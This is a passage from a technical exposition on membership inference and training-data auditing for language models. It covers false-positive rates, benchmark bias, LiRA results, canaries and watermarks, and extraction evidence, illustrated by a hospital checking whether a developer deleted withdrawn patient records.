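Their argument starts with the null hypothesis. "The record was not in the training data" has a clear meaning in a laboratory, where researchers draw the training set at random from a known pool. For a commercial model it is vague. It could cover every possible training set that lacks the record, including sets that contain a near-copy of it. Zhang and colleagues make it precise by imagining two worlds:

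1. The developer collects a dataset D that contains the record x.
2. The developer tosses a fair coin. On heads, the developer removes x, which leaves the dataset D₀. On tails, the developer keeps x, and the dataset is D₁.
3. The developer trains the model on whichever dataset results.

The null hypothesis is that the model was trained on D₀, which is D with only x removed. The record x can be a single text or a whole collection. If D also contains a second version of the lupus patient's summary, a flag caused by that version counts as a false positive. This definition closely fits the hospital's original dispute, in which everyone agrees that the developer of the diagnostic model had the 1,000 records and the question is whether it removed them before retraining.

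The false-positive rate then follows:

FPR = P(the test flags x, given that the developer trained the model on D₀)

This is the false-positive rate across models, for one record with the other data fixed. Measuring it requires the rest of the dataset, the exact training procedure and the money for many training runs, and an outsider usually has none of these. Testing other records on the finished model does not measure the same rate, as Zhang and colleagues showed with a record whose loss takes one of two values. The company can therefore always reply that its model would have behaved this way without the record, and the hospital has no false-positive rate to cite in response.

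Researchers have tried using carefully chosen records in place of the missing models, and judging the tested record by its rank among those records. Zhang and colleagues accept this approach if someone picked the tested record at random from the same set and the choice did not affect the model in any other way. They argue that the usual sources of comparison records either break these conditions or make the test too weak to be useful.

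### Records written after the training cutoff

The easiest way to find known non-members is by date. If the company stopped collecting data at the end of 2022, the model cannot have trained on a summary written in 2024. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 or later as non-members. But a language model may have a higher loss on the newer pages simply because they mention people and events that were not in its training data, so a low loss may show only that a text is old.

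*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the Pile. The Pile is a public collection of text with its own held-out test set, so members and non-members come from the same source. Duan and colleagues ran five membership tests that require no new shadow models. On Wikipedia text, the AUCs for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, were between 0.52 and 0.58. Replacing the non-members with Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards, while keeping the same model and tests, raised the AUCs to between 0.61 and 0.80.

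Part of the explanation is that ordinary texts share many phrases. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the original Wikipedia non-members also occur in the training data, compared with 13.9% for the newer articles. Picking non-members that overlap little with the training data has the same effect as picking newer ones. On medical papers from PubMed Central, the AUC of the plain loss test rose from 0.51 to 0.78 when Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less.

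They also found that a membership test can miss a text that differs slightly from the version in the training data. They replaced about 5% of the tokens in training texts with similar ones and set the threshold of the loss test to flag 10% of ordinary non-members. The test flagged no more than 2.5% of the altered texts, a lower rate than for ordinary non-members, presumably because the substituted words fitted a little less well. If the company trained on the original version of a discharge summary and the hospital tests a corrected one, the test may well fail to flag it.

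### Tests that never look at the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to tell members from non-members without querying any model. Some of their "blind" tests look for dates in a text and guess that it is a member if all of them are early enough. Others learn which words are more common among members. On all eight benchmarks they examined, a blind test did better than the best published membership test. The table shows five of them:

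| Benchmark | Non-members | Measure | Best membership test | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Pages from 2023 or later | TPR at an FPR of 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months | Papers from the month after the cutoff | TPR at an FPR of 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one earlier month | Papers from the month after the cutoff | TPR at an FPR of 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
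| LAION-MI (image captions) | Captions translated into English | TPR at an FPR of 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

For papers from all earlier months, the blind test uses only the citation years. It classifies a paper as a member if it cites nothing from 2022 or later, and all the papers it selected this way were members. Gulati and Wunder's deletion audit gave wrong results on the BookMIA collection even after exact retraining.

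The comparison was not entirely fair, because several of the blind tests learned from labelled members and non-members, while many membership tests use no labels. On WikiMIA, though, the simple date rule found 52.3% of members, which also beats the best membership test. Whichever test does better, a membership test's success at separating the two groups is not evidence about the model's training data if anyone can separate them without the model.

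The hospital's auditor can check the comparison set with a blind test. The auditor trains a simple word classifier to distinguish the withdrawn summaries from the comparison summaries, then tries it on summaries held back from training. If the classifier beats guessing, perhaps because the hospital changed its template in 2021 or began to prescribe a new drug, the comparison set is unsuitable. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the set is suitable. The LAION-MI dataset uses captions chosen so that a classifier could hardly tell members from non-members on average, yet Das and colleagues could still pick out some members with confidence from unusual features of their text. A mismatch matters most among the withdrawn patients with the most distinctive summaries, because a membership test is most likely to flag them.

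### Records from either side of the cutoff

An auditor can reduce the shift by narrowing the time gap between members and non-members. In *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) note that researchers mostly evaluate tests for language models on datasets assembled after training. To limit the resulting bias, they compared arXiv papers from February 2023, just before the cutoff of the open model OpenLLaMA, with arXiv papers from March. On this comparison, the one-month benchmark in the table, a blind test found only 2.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Some shift remained even over one month. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a file name connected with a conference deadline.

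Zhang and colleagues accept that this method can deal with most of the shift in the data, but they object that it works only for texts written shortly before the cutoff. Most of the hospital's summaries are probably years older. They also object that the cutoff may be wrong, since developers update their models. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data may be later than the official date. Some texts assumed to be non-members could therefore be members.

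The method also tends to test the wrong texts. A developer with a cutoff in February 2023 may have copied a website in 2021 and never gone back. None of the site's texts from February 2023 would then be members, even though the developer used everything the site had published before the copy. Older texts have also had more time to spread to other websites, so a model is more likely to have been trained on them repeatedly and to have memorised them.

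### What newer benchmarks have changed

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) warns that *WikiMIA-24* probably has the same bias as WikiMIA, because it moves the date boundary but keeps the collection method. In *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks*, Jiang, Liu and Koyejo instead sample members and non-members uniformly from pre-training data, remove duplicates within and between the two groups, and test statistically for any remaining difference.

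*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses open models whose developers released the order of the training data and checkpoints saved during training. A text that the model processed before a given checkpoint is a member for that checkpoint, and a text scheduled for later is a non-member. Both groups come from the same training data, so no one has to find similar non-members afterwards, and blind tests confirmed that the groups match. The existing membership tests that Wang and colleagues tried on this benchmark did not achieve statistically significant results. They could not include LiRA with newly trained reference models because training those models would have taken too much compute.

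The same thing happened with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* (Gomez, 2026) drew members and non-members from the same distribution, and every published test fell to an AUC of about 0.51. The paper also derives an upper limit on the average gap between the two groups' similarity scores. The limit is proportional to the number of passes through the data divided by the number of training examples. As the training set grew, the AUC of a test based on these scores fell from 0.94 to 0.51. A new test that uses the model's gradients did better than the earlier ones, but it needs access to the weights.

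Better benchmarks have therefore mostly shown that the low-compute tests are weak. These benchmarks do not resolve Zhang and colleagues' main objection, because a false-positive rate measured on Pythia may not hold for the company's model.

### Pooling weak signals over a collection

A test that can hardly detect a single text may still detect a thousand of them together. Dataset inference uses this to test whether a developer trained on a whole collection. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) propose it for language models in *LLM Dataset Inference*, after finding that tests of individual texts mostly detect differences in when the texts were written. The collection's owner needs a second set of texts that come from the same distribution but that the developer could not have used. Zhang and colleagues discuss the example of a newspaper that uses unpublished earlier drafts of its articles.

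A simple version compares the two sets' average scores. Suppose a test of individual summaries has an AUC of 0.55 and the scores are normally distributed. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would find only about 1.6% of members. But an AUC of 0.55 means that the average scores of members and non-members differ by d = 0.18 standard deviations. With n summaries in each set, the expected difference, measured in standard errors, is:

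z = d × √(n/2)

For 1,000 withdrawn summaries and 1,000 that the hospital never shared, z is about 4. Comparing the two groups' averages at a false-positive rate of 1% would detect a difference of this size about 95% of the time, even though the test is almost useless on a single summary.

However, the result applies only to the collection as a whole. If the company had trained on 100 of the 1,000 summaries, the average difference would be a tenth as large, and the same comparison would detect it less than 3% of the time. Even with a positive result, the lupus patient could not be certain whether the company had trained on her own summary.

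Pooling summaries makes the test more sensitive to bias as well as to real evidence of training. Suppose the company used none of the summaries, but the unshared ones are slightly harder to predict, by the same 0.18 standard deviations. The test would then give a false positive 95% of the time. With 10,000 summaries in each set, it would do so almost every time, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. At that sample size, even a bias of 0.05 standard deviations, which few people would notice, would produce a false positive about nine times in ten.

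Drafts probably have this kind of bias. A finished article is usually more polished and complete than an early draft, so it might be easier for a model to predict even if the model never trained on it. Zhang and colleagues consider it a more serious problem that publishing a text changes what other people write.

They give the example of Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list and could have called him Leo Osborne, a name about as common in Britain. The published text and the version with the other name would then be a perfectly matched pair. Suppose also that a developer removes every excerpt from the books and trains a model only on permissively licensed text such as Wikipedia. The null hypothesis is true, but the model will almost certainly assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry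 Potter and none about a wizard called Leo Osborne. An auditor relying on this comparison would wrongly conclude that the developer had used the books.

To measure the false-positive rate properly, someone would have to rewrite every mention of Harry Potter on the web, allow for the books' influence on everything else, such as the names parents choose for their children, and then train a new model. The same problem came up in court when some authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence that it was trained on them. A model trained only on the books' Wikipedia pages might be able to do that too.

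### What a strong test finds when someone pays for the models

Tests that use little compute had given weak results on language models, but better tests might still work. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, the revised version of their study of LiRA. The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between 10 million and about 1 billion parameters. Their training data came from C4, a large collection of web text. In each experiment, the researchers trained every model on a random half of the same pool, so members and non-members came from exactly the same distribution.

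In most experiments, LiRA used 128 reference models, about 64 trained with each text and 64 without it. Adding more made little difference, since doubling the number from 256 to 512 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. For the main comparison, Hayes and colleagues trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with a well-known rule for making the best use of computing power, and in a single pass through the data:

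| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than random guessing every time, but its AUC never reached 0.7, and its success did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Hayes and colleagues could not fully explain the drop in its success at 489 million parameters. When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, LiRA found more members in larger models. At low false-positive rates, its results also varied more from one large model to the next, and it failed badly against one audited model.

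Repetition made a much larger difference. LiRA's AUC against a model with 44 million parameters was 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset, but 0.744 after two passes through half of it, which involved the same number of tokens. Against a model with 140 million parameters trained on only about 524,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and was almost perfect after 13. The effect of dataset size was less regular. After one pass, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 for both the smallest and the largest datasets.

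These results suggest that the hospital's summaries would be hard to detect if the company used each of them once in a very large training run, and much easier to detect if it trained on a small medical collection several times. Longer texts and texts with rare words also tended to be easier to detect, so the summary of a patient with an unusual illness may be easier to detect here too.

### Individual results that change with the training run

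LiRA can have an AUC above 0.5 without giving a dependable answer about a particular text. Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models on random halves of 16.8 million texts and treated each model in turn as the audited one. For each text, they calculated how strongly LiRA identified it as a member of the training set of each model that had trained on it. The scores ranged from 0 to 1, where 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. The average score over all the texts was 0.543. For a typical text, the standard deviation across models was 0.143, more than three times the distance between that average and 0.5.

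Whether LiRA flags a single text depends partly on chance in training, as it did with CIFAR-10 photographs. Hayes and colleagues conclude that, even at modest false-positive rates, many of LiRA's decisions about single texts are statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, so some of its correct flags are luck. An accuser would face this problem even with 128 reference models, known training data and a perfect comparison set, and the hospital would have none of these. Hayes and colleagues describe calibrating the false-positive rate in practice as unresolved, mainly because developers and data owners would have to cooperate.

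### Using every token instead of the average

Hayes and colleagues present their results as an upper limit on what weaker tests could achieve in the same setting. But LiRA may not be the strongest test for text. It reduces each text to its average loss, which discards information about where the loss is low. Suppose the lupus patient's summary contains a rare drug name followed by an unusual dose. A model trained on the summary might be far better at predicting those few tokens and no better at the rest, and averaging over 128 tokens would hide most of the difference.

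*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) adapts LiRA to use the loss on every token. The auditor replaces LiRA's two normal curves with two multivariate normal distributions, which also describe how the losses on different tokens vary together. A text of 128 tokens requires estimating 8,256 variances and covariances from a few dozen shadow models. To make this feasible, the paper blends the measured covariances with a simpler pattern that treats the tokens as unrelated, and uses the same covariances for models trained with and without the text.

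The new version of LiRA was tested on two kinds of model, an older type of network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned Pythia with 1 billion parameters. Both were trained on a collection of short conversations in which people describe themselves. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, ordinary LiRA found hardly more members than guessing would, while the new version found up to 87.5 times as many. For strings of random tokens, a variant that ignored the links between tokens found more than 95% of members. With fewer than 16 shadow models, an auditor did slightly better by averaging the losses as before and sharing only the variance.

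A weak LiRA result therefore doesn't prove that a language model has retained too little for any test to detect. But Rossi and colleagues trained their models for seven or ten passes over the data, so it is unclear how much their method would improve detection on a model trained on each text only once. The method also needs shadow models, so it doesn't give the hospital a new way to test the company's model from outside.

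### How far the impossibility argument reaches

Zhang and colleagues' argument is strongest against an outsider who can only query a commercial model. Even there, they accept membership scores as a way to choose which texts to investigate, so the hospital could use them to decide which summaries to try to extract. For extraction, Zhang and colleagues give a rough limit on the chance of a false positive:

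FPR ≲ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible continuations

If the hospital tries 100 prompts and a billion continuations are plausible, a model that never saw the text has about a 1 in 10 million chance of producing the right one by luck. This estimate assumes that such a model would find all the continuations about equally likely. Nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, but a long, specific passage has an enormous number of them. A stock phrase such as "discharged home in stable condition" has very few, so its appearance would not prove that the model had seen the text.

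Some of the objections are also weaker for hospital records than for books. Few people write about a private discharge summary, so the Harry Potter problem hardly arises unless a doctor has published the case in a journal or sent a copy elsewhere. If the auditor can defend the claim that the withdrawn and comparison patients are alike, they can still measure the rate across patients on the finished model, which may support a statement about the batch.

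The argument is weaker still when the developer cooperates. The developer of the diagnostic model can supply the other records and the training code, so the only obstacle to measuring one patient's rate across models is the cost of the training runs. Zhang and colleagues agree that membership tests are sound when researchers control the training process in this way.

Even a cooperative company is unlikely to repeat the language model's full training run. It could train smaller models on the same data, as Hayes and colleagues did, but their results rose and fell unpredictably with model size, so an auditor can't assume error rates measured on a small model hold for a large one. The method in *CheckMIABench* takes less compute. If the company has kept a checkpoint and the order of its training data, the auditor can run the test on texts the model had not yet trained on at that point. This gives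 a trustworthy false-positive rate across texts for that checkpoint, but not for the finished model, which has since trained on those texts.

A large model is easiest to audit for data used in fine-tuning. If the company took a public language model and fine-tuned it on medical records, the auditor has to repeat only the fine-tuning. Rossi and colleagues did this 484 times with their billion-parameter model. But the audit could show only whether this company had used the lupus patient's summary in fine-tuning, not whether the public model's developer had already trained on it.

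## Planting random records in advance to fix the false-positive rate

No outsider can know how a commercial language model would have scored the lupus patient's discharge summary without training on it, so the hospital can't put a limit on the false-positive rate for her record. It can get a limit for a record that it invents. Zhang and colleagues recommend a test with four steps:

1. Before sharing any data, the hospital writes a list of N candidates of the same kind, such as 1,000 nine-digit reference numbers.
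2. It draws one candidate at random, plants it in the restricted files, and keeps the rest secret. The planted one is the canary.
3. Later, the auditor obtains the model's loss on all N candidates and ranks them from lowest to highest.
4. The auditor flags the canary if it ranks among the best k, for a k chosen in advance.

### Why the false-positive rate is at most k/N

Suppose the developer did not train on the canary, and the hospital's choice did not affect the model in any other way. The developer would then have produced the same model whichever candidate the hospital had drawn. That model gives each candidate a loss, and at most k candidates can rank among the best k. (Tied candidates all get the worst rank in their group, so there may be fewer than k.) The hospital drew each candidate with probability 1/N, so:

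P(the canary ranks among the best k, given that it was not used) ≤ k/N

The argument requires no assumptions about how the model behaves, so the limit holds for every possible model and therefore also on average over the randomness of training. With 1,000 candidates, flagging a canary only if it ranks in the top ten gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

The 1% limit holds even if the 1,000 candidates include the record whose loss is 0 in half of the models that never trained on it. Drawing that record could well lead to a false accusation, but the hospital has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing it, and the 1% already includes that risk.

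Several canaries give stronger evidence. Suppose the hospital plants 20, each drawn separately from its own list, and 18 of them rank in the better half of their lists. If the developer used none of them, each had at most a 50% chance of doing so. The chance of 18 or more is then at most:

(190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002

The three numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 18, 19 and 20 successes. Unlike flags on ordinary records, these 20 results are independent even if the model is unusual, because the hospital drew each canary separately.

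Both calculations require only the losses, not a shadow model, a set of similar patients or the developer's code. Commercial services often don't reveal losses, though a court could order a company to provide them. The auditor also has to choose the score beforehand, because trying five scores and reporting the best one raises the limit on the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%.

### The two conditions

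The first condition is that the owner drew the canary at random. An article and its unpublished drafts fail this condition because the published version was not chosen at random. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits whether models do better on the public wording of test questions, measured how much such a failure can distort an otherwise exact test. In one setting where the wordings were not equally easy, the test rejected its null hypothesis in more than two thirds of audits instead of the intended 5%, even though there was nothing to detect.

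The second condition is that the choice did not influence anything else in the training data. Harry Potter's name failed this condition because it spread far beyond the books. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a meaningless string as the canary and hiding it in a part of a web page that only automated crawlers will read. But if another site copies the page, including the string, a model may learn the canary from the copy. A high rank would then show that the text reached the developer, but not that the developer took it from the hospital.

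### Traps and watermarks in text

Mapmakers have long added fictitious streets to catch people who copy their maps. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same idea on CroissantLLM, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They inserted a different computer-generated sequence into each of thousands of books, between 1 and 1,000 times per book, and the model saw each book twice. The table gives the AUC of their best test, which divides the model's loss on a sequence by its loss under another language model:

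| Copies in the book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Two existing tests did little better than guessing on books without traps, so the traps did improve detection. But the owner has to insert a lot of text, because Meeus and colleagues describe only the 100-token traps with 1,000 copies as reliably detectable. Among these, the AUC was about 0.8 for the most surprising sequences, compared with 0.65 for the most predictable ones.

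Even with an AUC of 0.748, one trap gives only weak evidence. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, a trap the model trained on would rank in the best 1% of its list only about 8% of the time. Twenty such traps would give much stronger evidence. At least 15 of them would rank in the better half of their lists about 88% of the time if the model trained on them, compared with about 2% if it did not.

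Meeus and colleagues did not calculate a false-positive rate for an accusation. An owner can get one by generating many sequences in the same way, choosing one at random as the trap, and saving the others for the ranking test. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) applies this design to whole collections. The owner adds the same random string to every document, and the auditor later compares the model's loss on that string with its losses on unused random strings.

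Wei and colleagues tested whether this could work on a very large model by looking for hashes already in the training data of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Hashes are strings of apparently random characters that programmers compute from files. They reliably detected hashes that occurred at least about 90 times. Some of the longest hashes occurred only 12 times but had losses more than ten standard deviations below the average for random strings.

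These results look much better than CroissantLLM's, where 100 copies of a 50-token trap were almost undetectable. This may be because BLOOM is over a hundred times larger and was trained on far less text for its size. The placement of the copies may matter too. Wei and colleagues found that two long hashes were hard to detect even though they occurred many times in BLOOM's data, and that most of these occurrences were in a single document. The hospital should therefore spread a repeated canary over many summaries.

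Wei and colleagues also tested a less conspicuous mark, which replaces ordinary letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets. The text looks the same to readers but is split into different tokens for the model. This mark became harder to detect when several owners used it in the same training data, because the model learned to predict the altered spellings in general. Random strings did not have this problem.

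Another kind of watermark affects the choice of words. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and a language model writes or rewrites the text with a slight preference for green ones. A model trained on this text may pick up the preference, which an auditor can detect by counting green tokens in its output. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this works when only 5% of the training text has the watermark, but 1,000 discharge summaries would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's training data. The hospital would also have to let a language model reword its medical records.

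### Randomising real records

The owner can also randomise a harmless detail of the real data instead of adding invented text. *RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this for code. The programmer makes several versions of each file that differ only in the name of a variable, publishes one at random, and keeps the others private. If a model did not train on the file, the published version is equally likely to have any rank among them. The auditor adds up the ranks over all the files and tests whether the total is too low to be chance.

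Making more than two versions of each file helps an auditor detect training on a small collection. An earlier method made two versions and counted how often the published one had the lower loss. With ten files, the published version must have the lower loss at least nine times to keep the false-positive rate below 5%, because eight or more happens 5.5% of the time by chance. With 100 versions of each file, it only needs an average loss rank of 35 or better, so the auditor can combine many small differences. With the false-positive rate limited to 5%, RepoMark detected more than 90% of the small repositories that models had trained on, while the best earlier method detected about 54%.

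The hospital could vary the layout of its summaries or the wording of standard phrases in this way. This would put the marks in the patients' own records, but the result would still apply only to the collection as a whole, because each summary gives only one or a few ranks.

A data custodian who controls what the developer receives can randomly choose which whole records to include. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble*, a study of memorisation in language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They randomly assigned book passages, biographies and test questions to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data, and removed existing documents that matched them. The texts assigned to 0 copies are known non-members that differ from the others only by chance. The models memorised a text better when its copies made up a larger share of the training data, and could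 forget texts that appeared only early in training.

Holding back a random tenth of its patients' records gives the hospital an equally fair comparison set. This could also solve the problem that patients who withdraw consent are unusual, because some of them will be in the group whose records went to the developer and others in the group held back. As long as patients don't know their group when they decide whether to withdraw, the two sets of withdrawn patients should differ only by chance. After a proper deletion, their scores should look alike.

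Planting random records in advance gives a sound false-positive rate across patients, but a high score for the lupus patient could still be a quirk of this training run.

### Many canaries in a single training run

Researchers use the same randomness to check claims of differential privacy. These audits used to require hundreds of training runs, some with a chosen record and some without it. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) train only one model, tossing a separate coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it. The auditor guesses that the canaries with the most member-like scores were included and the least member-like were left out, and may skip the rest.

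If the model reveals nothing about the coin tosses, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, and the number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution. This is also the null hypothesis in a dispute over use. If the developer never touched the batch, its model can't contain information about the hospital's coins. For a training method with a privacy guarantee of ε, and ignoring δ, the chance of a correct guess rises to at most:

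e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1)

Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and gets 800 right. To allow for luck at 95% confidence, Steinke and colleagues' formula subtracts √(½ × 1,000 × ln 20), or about 39. That leaves 761 out of 1,000, so ε must be at least ln(0.761/0.239), or about 1.16. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, they showed that ε was at least 1.8 for a classifier with a proven limit of 4. They needed access to the weights at every training step, and the canaries reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

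Later work has mostly tried to make the canaries easier to detect. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) compares the original method with a variant in which the trainer includes one canary from each of many sets and the auditor guesses which. This is the hospital's test with 20 lists, except that the auditor succeeds only if the included canary ranks first. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts the pixels of canary images to make them easier to detect. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) selects canaries by estimating how each one would influence the model, and scores them with the plain loss because a single-run audit does not use shadow models. For fine-tuned language models, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) repeats its canaries and keeps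 only those with a perplexity between 28 and 110, a range that had worked well in earlier experiments.

An auditor can use any of these improvements without raising the false-positive rate, as long as the random draw comes last. A better canary increases the test's power, but a model that never saw the data still contains no information about which candidate the owner drew. But a single run loses some information. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that Steinke and colleagues' method can underestimate ε even when the private algorithm is very simple and every setting is carefully tuned.

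In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments, including one with canaries, in a single training run of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added random, rare or unlikely tokens to the ends of conversations and put each conversation into the training data 1, 4 or 16 times. Rare tokens were the easiest to detect and gave some signal even after one appearance. Sixteen appearances doubled the measured leakage. The other kinds of token leaked significantly only after 16 appearances.

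The study also tested a watermark that only the developer can apply. During training, the developer adds random noise to the numbers that represent some of the tokens, then later checks whether the model's gradients line up with that noise. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected more of the marked texts than the 1% expected by chance, especially those used late in training. This watermark worked best among marks that the model saw only once. The ordinary loss test found nothing in unmarked texts.

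A model trained with all ten experiments included answered 55.15% of a set of unrelated test questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without them. A developer that wants to make its future deletions checkable could therefore probably plant some canaries of its own with little loss of accuracy.

### What planted records cannot settle

The hospital must plant a canary before the developer trains on the data. If it shared the 1,000 summaries years ago without one, it can't use this test now. One canary for the whole archive would show that the developer had used the archive, but not whether the developer later deleted the records of 1,000 particular patients. To check that deletion, the hospital would need a separate random string in every patient's file, because it can't predict who will withdraw consent. Each string would have to go where no doctor could mistake it for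 medical information.

Even then, a detected canary shows that the developer used the file or batch containing the canary, but not that the developer used a particular natural record. Someone could have removed the lupus patient's summary before training. The canary also doesn't show that the model remembers her summary, because the hospital designed the canary to be memorable.

Developers may remove canaries by accident, because many delete duplicate text. A canary that depends on 1,000 identical copies would not survive sentence-by-sentence deduplication. Meeus and colleagues argue that most developers remove only duplicate documents, since finer filtering takes a lot of computation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, which are canaries whose copies differ slightly, so a search for exact duplicates misses them. It concedes that an informed and determined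 developer could still remove them.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, added a filter to private training that discards suspicious-looking examples as training goes on. Standard audits of the filtered models then estimated ε to be close to 0, and the models lost hardly any accuracy. The proven privacy guarantee stayed the same, so the estimates may have been low only because the filter removed the canaries. In the hospital's case, a filter like this could remove an invented patient with a random diagnosis and leave the real patients in.

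An undetected canary is therefore weak evidence that the developer did not use the data. The developer may have filtered out the canary, or the test may have had too little power. CroissantLLM was trained on every trap in the table, and most were nearly undetectable.

### Verbatim extraction as evidence of use

A hospital that planted no records can still try to make the model reproduce a summary. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test, in which the real continuation of a prompt must rank first among all the plausible ones. They use this to derive a rough limit on matches that occur by chance.

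Suppose a model that never saw the lupus patient's summary would have a 50% chance of guessing each next token correctly, a high estimate for a detailed medical history. Its chance of getting 50 tokens in a row would be 0.5⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁵. Even with 1,000 different prompts, the chance of a lucky match would be only about 1 in 10¹². But if each token is 99% predictable, the chance of getting all 50 from a single prompt is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. So the passage has to be unpredictable as well as long. The prompts should be short and few, and must not contain the answer.

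Bordt and Pawelczyk took 1,000 sequences that an existing model could complete word for word, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model. The new model still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the sequences were software licences and other standard text, which the model could presumably learn from slightly different copies. A verbatim match on such text is therefore weak evidence that the developer used a particular document.

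For a discharge summary, the hospital should choose a passage with details specific to one patient and check that no other copy was available to the developer. It can also give the same prompts to a model trained before the doctor wrote the summary. If that model produces the passage too, the match is not evidence that the developer trained on the summary.

Successful extraction of such a passage can identify one patient's record, which a canary can't do. But extraction works only on text that the model has memorised very well. Wei and colleagues note that most training text can't be reproduced exactly, and that most owners' works are copied across the internet less often than a large newspaper's articles. The hospital's summaries are private, so a model is even less likely to have seen them many times.

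## Reporting a finding and answering a challenge to it

A membership score, a detected canary and an extracted passage support different claims, so an audit report should begin with the claim that the auditor tested. The rest of the report should let a reader judge how strong the evidence is, and let the developer repeat the test. For the hospital's first audit, it could contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
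|---|---|
| Claim tested | The developer trained the current model on the withdrawn records |
| Access | Probabilities for every diagnosis, but no weights |
| Records tested | All 1,000 withdrawn records |
| Comparison set | 1,000 records the hospital never shared, matched on diagnosis, ward, age and year before any scoring |
| Shadow models | 64, trained with the developer's code on other patients' records |
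| Nominal FPR | 1% |
| Achieved FPR | 10 of 1,000 comparison records, or 1% (95% interval 0.5% to 1.8%) |
| TPR | 400 of 1,000 records the developer admits using, or 40% (95% interval 37% to 43%) |
| Withdrawn records flagged | 49 |
| Precision at a base rate of 1% | 29% (18% to 46%) |
| Precision at 10% | 82% (71% to 90%) |
| Precision at 50% | 98% (96% to 99%) |

The ranges for precision account only for uncertainty in the false-positive rate. The power applies to the withdrawn records only if they resemble the ones the developer admits using. The report should also list every score and threshold the auditor tried.

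If the test were equally likely to flag records from either group, the chance that at least 49 of the 59 flags would fall among the withdrawn records would be less than one in a million. If the two groups are alike, the hospital can be confident that the developer kept some of the withdrawn records, but it can't be confident about which ones.

### Two specimen findings

For one flagged patient, the report could say:

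> The test flagged this patient's record, but it also flagged 10 of 1,000 similar records that the developer never received. If one in ten of the withdrawn records was in the training data, a flagged record has about an 82% chance of being one of them (71% to 90%). If one in 100 was, the chance is about 29% (18% to 46%). A near-copy of the record could also have caused this result. The finding is a reason to inspect the developer's training records, but it doesn't prove that the developer used this patient's record.

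Suppose that the test had instead flagged only ten withdrawn records:

> The test flagged 10 of 1,000 withdrawn records and 10 of 1,000 similar records that the developer never received. This is no evidence that the developer kept any of the withdrawn records. With 95% confidence, at most about 16 of them are still in the training data if the false-positive rate is 1%, or about 27 if it is 0.5%. The test misses about 60% of the records used in training, so this result does not show that any particular patient's record is absent from the training data.

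### Choosing the threshold to suit the use

The right threshold depends on what will happen to a flagged record. A standard result in decision theory is that the auditor minimises the expected cost of mistakes by flagging a record when:

likelihood ratio > (1 − π)/π × (cost of a false flag ÷ cost of a missed member)

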